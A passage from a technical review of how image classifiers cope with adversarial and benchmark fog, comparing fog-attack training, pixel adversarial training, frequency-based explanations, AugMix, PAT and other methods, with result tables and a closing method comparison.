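Training on thin fog barely lowers accuracy on clear images. The best classifier at ε = 128 labels 85.8% of images correctly under attack, while an ordinary network labels about 87% of clear images correctly. The fog-trained classifier presumably does at least as well on clear images as on attacked ones, so it loses about a point at most.

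Thick fog is different because the training batches contain no clear photographs. With a limit of 8,192, only 0.3% of the random strengths are low enough to add less than a tenth as much fog as scene (c < 0.1). Over 90 epochs, the average photograph appears in nearly clear air 0.3 times, compared with 4.5 times at a limit of 512. A classifier trained at the top limit must therefore largely extrapolate to clear weather. Kang and colleagues report that training against larger distortions lowers clean accuracy, though they say this of their attacks as a whole, not of fog in particular.

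Training against any one of the attacks left classifiers with low UAR scores against several of the others, and sometimes made them less robust than classifiers with no adversarial training. In an example OpenAI describes as typical, light L∞ training improves robustness to both L∞ and L1 attacks, but further training reduces robustness to L1 while robustness to L∞ stays about the same.

A classifier trained on fog could easily become more vulnerable to pixel noise. If it copes with thick fog by amplifying faint contrast, it may amplify faint noise as well. Restoring a scene that keeps 3% of its contrast takes a gain of about 33, so a perturbation of one brightness level would have the effect of 33 levels. But a network can learn to apply this gain only where contrast is low, in which case clear pictures would be no more vulnerable than before.

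Defences that score well against one of Fog, Snow and Gabor tend to score well against the other two, while Fog scores correlate little with scores against pixel attacks or Elastic. Kang and colleagues computed each correlation over only seven defences, leaving out those trained on either attack in the pair. The correlations therefore show that some networks resist all three attacks, but not that training on fog helps against snow.

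The obvious remedy for poor transfer is to train on two attacks at once, by computing both for each photograph and learning from the one with the higher loss. Kang and colleagues tried this with L∞ and three partners (L2, L1 and Elastic), and it went badly at the larger strengths:

| Training | Accuracy under L∞, training pictures | Accuracy under L∞, new pictures | Accuracy under Elastic, new pictures |
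|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ alone (ε = 8) | 81% | 74% | – |
| Elastic alone (ε = 4) | – | – | 76% |
| Both, first random seed | 90% | 35% | 74% |
| Both, second random seed | 89% | 47% | 44% |

The jointly trained networks memorized their training pictures and did much worse on new ones, and the result depended heavily on the random seed. At small attack strengths, joint training worked nearly as well as training on each attack alone. The joint training didn't include fog. Smooth fog is probably easier to fit than Elastic, so joint training on fog and L∞ might do better, but no result supports this.

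### Whether it helps in benchmark fog

Kang and colleagues also tested their classifiers on the 100-class version of ImageNet-C. Training against weak attacks generally raised average accuracy across the corruptions, while training against strong ones often lowered it, mostly because accuracy on clean images had dropped.

They discuss two attacks that have a corruption of the same type, JPEG and Elastic. Training on stronger JPEG attacks kept improving accuracy under JPEG attacks but reduced it under ordinary JPEG compression, though the classifiers still beat an undefended network on compressed images. Training on strong Elastic attacks also began to reduce accuracy under random warping. They suspect that ordinary corruptions are so much milder than attacks that the extra robustness doesn't make up for the lost accuracy on clean images.

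Fog could behave the same way, and the choice of limit would then matter a great deal. ImageNet-C fog corresponds to strengths between about 383 and 765. The share of training pictures that fall in this band is easy to work out:

| Training limit ε | Training pictures as thick as benchmark fog | Thicker | Thinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| 1,024 | 37% | 25% | 37% |
| 2,048 | 19% | 63% | 19% |
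| 8,192 | 5% | 91% | 5% |

A limit of about 1,000 would suit the benchmark best. With a limit of 8,192, nine tenths of the classifier's training uses fog thicker than any in the benchmark.

No controlled test has settled whether the search helps here. Such a test would require training two ResNet-50s on fog from the same program, at the same strengths and for the same number of epochs, one with random coefficients and the other with searched coefficients, then scoring both on benchmark fog and optimized fog. Kang and colleagues trained only with searched coefficients.

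The training is already done, though, because their public code includes ResNet-50s trained against each attack, including fog, at the six calibrated strengths. Testing one of them on benchmark fog at all five severities takes 25,000 forward passes, or a few minutes. The earlier doubts about the released models' accuracy apply here too.

### Searching the settings of a learned fog generator

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, also trained classifiers on weather images whose settings they found by search, but they used a learned renderer. They argue that no formula describes how to change the weather in a photograph. That is too strong for fog, which the scattering model describes, but a learned renderer does avoid the need for a depth map.

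Their renderer is MUNIT, a neural network that translates pictures from one collection into the style of another. They train it on a set of clear photographs and a set of foggy ones, which need no labels and needn't show the same scenes. The network learns to separate what a picture shows from the conditions in which it was taken. Eight numbers between 0 and 1 describe the conditions, and changing them changes the fog.

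With the renderer fixed, they train the classifier in one of three ways, each with a number k that sets the effort:

- Model-based Robust Training (MRT) draws k random settings and trains on the ones with the highest loss.
- Model-based Adversarial Training (MAT) takes k gradient steps on the eight numbers, as PGD would, and trains on the result.
- Model-based Data Augmentation (MDA) trains on random settings and doesn't look for bad ones.

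MRT and MAT also add the loss on the clear photograph to every update, with a weight between 0 and 1. This addresses the main weakness of the fog training by Kang and colleagues, which uses almost no clear photographs at the higher limits.

Random search makes much more sense here than for diamond-square fog. By the linear estimate from earlier, the best of 10 random settings achieves 31% of the possible rise in the loss with 8 numbers to set, and 0.35% with 65,535.

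However, the pseudocode for MRT loses most of this advantage. The accompanying text describes keeping the worst setting for each photograph, but the pseudocode adds up the loss over the whole batch and keeps the draw with the highest total. In a large batch, high losses on some photographs and low losses on others cancel out. With 64 photographs and 10 draws, choosing for each photograph raises the average loss by about 1.5 standard deviations, while choosing for the whole batch raises it by about 0.2, so MRT as written in the pseudocode is close to plain augmentation.

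A smaller problem with MAT is that its pseudocode starts all eight numbers at 0, a corner of the allowed range, so the search begins from the same conditions for every photograph in every epoch. A random start would cover more of the range without extra computation.

Robey and colleagues report that their methods beat ordinary training, pixel-based adversarial training and existing augmentation methods across twelve datasets, by as much as 30 points on parts of ImageNet-C. Their work covers fog, but the conditions they name alongside the 30-point figure are snow, contrast, brightness and frost. These results also compare their methods with other people's, so they don't isolate what the search adds. That requires comparing MAT with MDA on the same fog renderer, since the two differ mainly in whether training searches for settings the classifier handles badly.

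A learned renderer copies the fog in its training photographs. If the benchmark's own program generated that fog, a high score on the benchmark mostly measures how well the renderer reproduces the program's fog.

This line of work has advanced little since. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reprints the paper in its part on data shifts. Kanwal, Shah and colleagues studied haze attacks and a defence against them in 2021 (cited in *Fooling the Image Dehazing Models by First Order Gradient*, 2023), but for person re-identification, which matches photographs of the same person from different cameras. Such systems rank images by similarity instead of choosing a label, so the results wouldn't translate into ImageNet accuracy.

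### How fog training goes wrong

A classifier trained on fog will have a fog UAR near 100 almost by definition, because UAR divides its accuracy by that of classifiers trained the same way, so its faults show up only in other tests.

The most likely fault in a classifier trained on optimized fog is that it has learned the quirks of one fog generator. If the training code always crops the same 224 × 224 window from the 256 × 256 map, the creases in diamond-square fog fall on the same pixels in every training image, and the classifier can learn to ignore them there. Testing it on randomly shifted maps would reveal this. A classifier that handles Perlin fog but fails in depth-based haze has probably learned to rely on contrast falling by the same proportion across the whole image.

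A classifier trained on fog of a single strength is most accurate near that strength and less accurate on both sides of it, so it may do worse in light mist than in thick fog. Drawing the strength ε at random mostly prevents this, but a uniform draw favors thick fog. With ε limited to 2,048, half the training pictures keep less than 20% of the scene's light. Drawing the transmission uniformly between 0.11 and 1 would cover the same range of fog, and half the pictures would then keep less than 56%.

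When the search inside the training loop is too weak, it produces ordinary random fog but takes eleven times the computation. The simplest check is to record the loss at the first and last of the 10 steps. If it barely rises, the search isn't working. A weak search can also hide a worse problem. Kang and colleagues note that many early attempts at adversarial training only appeared to work, because the networks had learned to give the attacker useless gradients. One sign of this is that fog computed on a different fog-trained classifier causes more errors than fog computed on the classifier itself, which shouldn't happen because an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it.

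Very thick fog can also teach the classifier to use cues unrelated to the object. If the fog hides the object so well that nobody could name it, the classifier still has to give the right label in training, and may do so from the background or from brightness differences too small to survive in an image file. Rounding the test pictures to whole brightness levels removes those differences. To check for reliance on the background, it helps to cover the object with a grey patch before adding the fog and see how often the label stays the same.

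## What other kinds of training do to fog robustness

The usual defence, training against small pixel changes, helps against most attacks in the 2020 version of the benchmark, but not much against fog. Kang and colleagues report a mean UAR of 14.0 over the six test attacks for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100, and 50.7 after L2 training with a limit of 2,400. The UAR improved substantially against every attack except Fog, even against Elastic, Gabor and Snow, which look nothing like L2 noise. If the UAR against Fog did not change, it rose by an average of 44 points against the other five.

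This training lowered accuracy on clear pictures from 86.7% to 76.8%. Adding L∞ attacks to the L2 training doubled the computation and raised the mean UAR to only 50.9.

If the attacker spreads an L2 limit of 2,400 evenly over the picture, each value changes by about 6 brightness levels. Fog changes pixels much more, but the size of the change can't fully explain the failure. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (2021), Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested small networks on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C. On average, frost changes a picture in that dataset at least as much as fog does, at every severity. Training against tiny L2 changes raised accuracy in frost from 80.6% to 86.9% but lowered accuracy in fog from 88.5% to 77.5%.

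### Broad patterns and fine patterns

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) offers a better explanation. A Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of striped waves, where broad stripes are low frequencies and fine stripes are high frequencies. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. Random grain has equal amounts of every frequency, so a larger share of it is high-frequency than in a photograph. Fog and contrast changes mainly affect low frequencies.

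One experiment tested which frequencies a network tolerates by adding one wave at a time, always with the same L2 size, to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. An ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained on pixel attacks, or on pictures with added Gaussian noise (random grain), made far fewer errors than the ordinary network at high frequencies and somewhat more at the very lowest. When the added noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of the other two.

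The table gives their accuracies on clear pictures and on three benchmark corruptions, averaged over the severities. Shot noise is a kind of grain.

| Data | Training or filter | Clear | Fog | Contrast | Shot noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 96.3% | 90.0% | 82.3% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 93.7% | 71.9% | 57.0% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixel attacks | 87.3% | 72.6% | 77.0% | 82.8% |
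| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment | 96.9% | 94.6% | 95.3% | 78.3% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 76.2% | 57.2% | 44.5% | 42.9% |
| ImageNet | Gaussian noise | 74.3% | 47.4% | 35.8% | 68.2% |
| ImageNet | AutoAugment | 77.3% | 65.3% | 56.6% | 58.5% |
| ImageNet | Filter that removes fine patterns | 70.8% | 40.3% | 34.7% | 48.9% |
| ImageNet | Filter that removes broad patterns | 75.0% | 64.6% | 49.1% | 38.4% |

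Training with Gaussian noise lowered accuracy by 18 points on CIFAR-10 fog and 10 points on ImageNet fog, far more than it did on clear images. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) had already reported in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that noise training and adversarial training both significantly reduce accuracy in severe fog and at severely reduced contrast.

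The two filter rows are the most direct evidence for the frequency account. Yin and colleagues filtered out either the finest or the broadest patterns in each image before it reached the network. On ImageNet, removing the broad patterns raised accuracy in fog by 7 points and lowered it on clear pictures by only 1. Removing them is similar to subtracting local average brightness, which a fog-trained network could learn to do. On CIFAR-10, removing the broad patterns lowered accuracy in fog by 2 points.

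All these figures are for random fog, while the puzzling UAR result is for optimized fog. Another of their measurements helps connect the two. They ran PGD on pixels and took the Fourier transform of the changes that fooled each network. The changes spread evenly over all frequencies for an ordinary network, but shifted towards low frequencies for a network trained on pixel attacks. Pixel training thus seems to leave the network most exposed to broad patterns, which are what a fog attacker controls. This would explain why L2 training didn't help against Fog, but it's an inference from pixel attacks. An evaluator could test it on an L2-trained network by letting the search change only the coarse levels of the diamond-square map, and then only the fine ones.

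### Low-frequency noise didn't fix it

If training on fine grain helps against fine grain, then training on broad noise might help in fog. Yin and colleagues tried this. They measured how much benchmark fog changes each frequency of a CIFAR-10 picture, generated random noise with the same strengths, and trained a network on pictures with that "fog noise" added. It became more robust to low-frequency waves, as they intended, but its accuracy in benchmark fog fell at every severity:

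| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Fog-noise training | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

One proposed explanation is that photographs carry most of their information in low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore fine patterns without losing much but can't ignore broad ones as easily.

Another likely reason is that fog reduces the scene's contrast, while fog noise adds a cloudy pattern to a scene at full contrast. The network therefore never has to recognize a faint object during training, which is the harder part of seeing through fog. Networks trained on noise also do badly on the contrast corruption, which only reduces contrast and adds no pattern. The network trained on pixel attacks fits this explanation less well, since it lost only 5 points on the contrast corruption, compared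 with 9 on clear pictures.

Training on a wide mixture of other corruptions did not help much either. In a separate experiment, Yin and colleagues trained networks on every corruption they could generate except the one they were testing. The network tested on fog reached 90.6% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for the ordinary network. The same procedure raised accuracy under glass blur from 56.8% to 85.0%, so it can work very well for some corruptions.

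### Weaker pixel attacks

Kireev and colleagues argue that adversarial training gained a poor reputation on common corruptions because researchers used perturbation limits that were too large. With the standard L∞ limit of 8/255, their network averaged 73.8% accuracy over the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, slightly below ordinary training. With a limit of 1/255, it averaged 82.7%. The best L2 limit was 0.1, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over an image, that changes each value by less than 0.5/255.

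Their results support the claim for the average but not for fog:

| L2 limit in training | 0 (ordinary) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | 74.6% | 78.2% | 81.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |
| Frost | 80.6% | 84.4% | 87.5% | 86.9% | 79.7% | 71.5% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 80.8% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 65.9% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |

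Accuracy on fog and contrast falls at every step, even at a limit of 0.01. At the limit with the best average accuracy, accuracy in fog is 11 points lower than with ordinary training, while accuracy on clear pictures is only 1.5 points lower.

Such a small limit has a large effect because the attack uses the most damaging direction, which random noise rarely does. If the network's output changes in proportion to its input, a worst-case change with a total size of 0.1 moves the output about as far as random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, or 25 brightness levels, in every value. Training against the tiny attack therefore teaches the network to tolerate heavy grain. In fog with t = 0.4, an edge of 64 levels shrinks to 26, and a network that has learned to treat differences of that size as grain may overlook it.

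AdvProp, a variant of adversarial training, loses almost no accuracy in fog. It trains on both clear and attacked pictures but gives each kind its own batch normalization layers, which rescale the values inside the network. At test time it uses only the layers for clear pictures. In tests by Kireev and colleagues, AdvProp averaged 82.9% accuracy over the corruptions, and its 88.2% in fog nearly matched ordinary training. Its accuracy on the contrast corruption still fell by 8 points. The researchers don't consider it clearly better overall, because a simpler method has about the same average accuracy and trains faster, but AdvProp is much more accurate in fog.

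### Networks that never trained on attacks

Some training methods improve fog robustness without using attacks. Kang and colleagues ran their Fog attack on several networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, restricting their predictions to the 100 classes of ImageNet-100. This restriction makes the task easier, so their clear-picture accuracies are not comparable with the 86.7% of the first network in this section. The last column converts the UAR into average accuracy over the six fog strengths.

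| Network and training | Clear | Fog UAR | Average accuracy in optimized fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 94.2% | 15.8 | 12% |
| ResNet-50, Stylized ImageNet | 94.6% | 16.2 | 12% |
| ResNet-50, Patch Gaussian | 93.6% | 23.9 | 18% |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 95.1% | 28.6 | 21% |
| ResNeXt-101, ordinary | 95.9% | 14.1 | 11% |
| ResNeXt-101, about a billion images | 97.1% | 26.2 | 20% |

Training on Stylized ImageNet, which repaints the training photographs in other visual styles so that networks rely less on texture, made almost no difference in fog. AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of a photograph, nearly doubled the fog UAR. Training on a billion images helped ResNeXt-101 about as much. ResNeXt-101 is a larger network, so its result should be compared with its own baseline of 14.1 rather than ResNet-50's 15.8.

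Patch Gaussian adds grain to only a small part of each photograph. Adding grain to the whole picture hurts performance in benchmark fog, but Patch Gaussian raised the fog UAR by 8 points, more than it raised the score for any other attack. One possible reason is that most of each picture keeps its fine detail. The gain is less impressive beside the small ResNet-18, which has a fog UAR of 20.3 with no special training.

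AugMix and AutoAugment both apply varied random alterations, and AutoAugment raised accuracy in benchmark fog by 8 points on ImageNet. Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast operations, so its success with contrast changes didn't come from training on them. These results are the best evidence that varied augmentation helps in both random and optimized fog, though the two kinds of fog were tested in different papers with different methods.

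Even the best of these networks mislabels almost four fifths of the optimized foggy pictures, against about a quarter for a fog-trained network.

### Results from 2023

Those networks date from 2019 and 2020. Three newer approaches did well in the tests that Kaufmann and colleagues ran in 2023, all measured by UA2:

- Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) limits the attacker by an estimate of how different two pictures look to a person. The estimate comes from the internal features of an image classifier. A further method, variational regularization (VR), penalizes a network whose high-level features vary too much.
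- PixMix blends training photographs with fractals and other intricate pictures. Kaufmann and colleagues combined it with L∞ training.
- Meta Noise Generation (MNG) trains a generator that learns which noise to add so that the classifier withstands several kinds of pixel attack at once.

| Data | Training | Clear | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | Ordinary | 88.7% | 3.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | L2 attacks | 71.6% | 25.0% |
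| ImageNet-100 | PAT | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | PAT with VR | 69.4% | 29.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | PixMix alone (a smaller network) | 95.1% | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ attacks (8/255) | 84.3% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ attacks (8/255) with PixMix | 87.1% | 47.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | MNG | 88.9% | 51.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 attacks, 50 million generated pictures | 95.2% | 51.2% |

Adding PixMix to L∞ training improved both UA2 and accuracy on clear pictures. So did using a training set a thousand times larger than CIFAR-10, with images generated by a diffusion model. The advantages of PAT and MNG are smaller than the paper's main text suggests. The text compares PAT with a baseline of 22.6%, but the appendix lists an L2-trained network at 25.0%, which leaves PAT a lead of about one point. For MNG, the text uses an L2 baseline of 21.4%, although an L∞-trained network in the same table scored 39.8%.

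UA2 excludes fog, so these results are only indirect evidence about fog robustness, and there is reason to doubt that the gains carry over. L2 training raises UA2 but did not substantially improve robustness to Fog in 2020. It did improve robustness to Snow, so Snow is not a safe substitute for fog either. AugMix has the best fog UAR of the networks trained without attacks but barely raises UA2.

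PAT and MNG both build on adversarial training and may share its weakness in fog. There is some direct evidence of this weakness for perceptual training. Kireev and colleagues developed a faster approximation, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), that perturbs the network's internal layers as well as the picture. RLAT averaged 84.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, better than L2 training, but only 76.7% in fog, almost 12 points below ordinary training. These results are for RLAT rather than PAT, and for benchmark fog rather than optimized fog, but they give developers who need fog robustness reason not to assume that PAT provides it. The effect of PixMix with L∞ training is harder to predict, because the blended pictures might help in fog, as AugMix does, while the L∞ attacks might hurt.

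### Choosing a method

The table compares each method with an ordinary network from the same experiments. It also gives each method's training compute relative to ordinary training, in passes through the network or in hours where the researchers timed it.

| Method | Effect in fog | Change in clear accuracy | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized fog | UAR near 100 | About −1 point with thin fog, probably worse with thick fog | 11 times |
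| AugMix | UAR 15.8 → 28.6 | +0.9 | 1 to 3 times |
| A billion images | UAR 14.1 → 26.2 | +1.2 | A billion labelled or tagged images |
| Patch Gaussian | UAR 15.8 → 23.9 | −0.6 | About the same |
| L2 attacks, limit 2,400 | No substantial gain in UAR | −9.9 | 11 times |
| L2 attacks, limit 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | Benchmark fog 88.5% → 77.5% | −1.5 | 1.6 times |
| AdvProp (CIFAR-10) | Benchmark fog 88.5% → 88.2% | −0.4 | Up to 3 times |
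| PAT | No score for Fog | −13.7 | About 12 times |

AugMix takes up to three times as much compute because its full version compares the network's predictions on the original image and two altered copies. The PAT figure comes from Kireev and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 runs took 0.8 hours for ordinary training, 1.8 hours for RLAT and 9.4 hours for a fast version of PAT.

If an attacker can tune the fog, training on optimized fog is the only option with a large measured gain. No other method in the table has a UAR above 29. It makes sense to keep clear images in every batch, for the reasons given in the previous section.

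For ordinary bad weather, AugMix or AutoAugment is the natural first choice because both improved fog results without reducing accuracy on clear images, and neither needs attack steps. Pretraining on a very large image dataset probably helps too, but we can't tell from the table whether its gain adds to AugMix's.

A developer who also has to defend against pixel attacks has a harder choice, because the usual defence tends to lower accuracy in fog. Raising the L2 limit from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered accuracy in CIFAR-10 fog by another 16 points, so the limit should be no larger than the pixel threat requires. AdvProp kept its accuracy in random fog, but only on 32 × 32 pixel images, and it's unclear how much pixel robustness it keeps when it runs with its clear-image layers. Adding fog to the attacks used in training is the obvious alternative, but it is untested.

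Running the Fog attack on a few hundred images before and after any change in training would reveal a loss of fog robustness that a mean score over many attacks hides.
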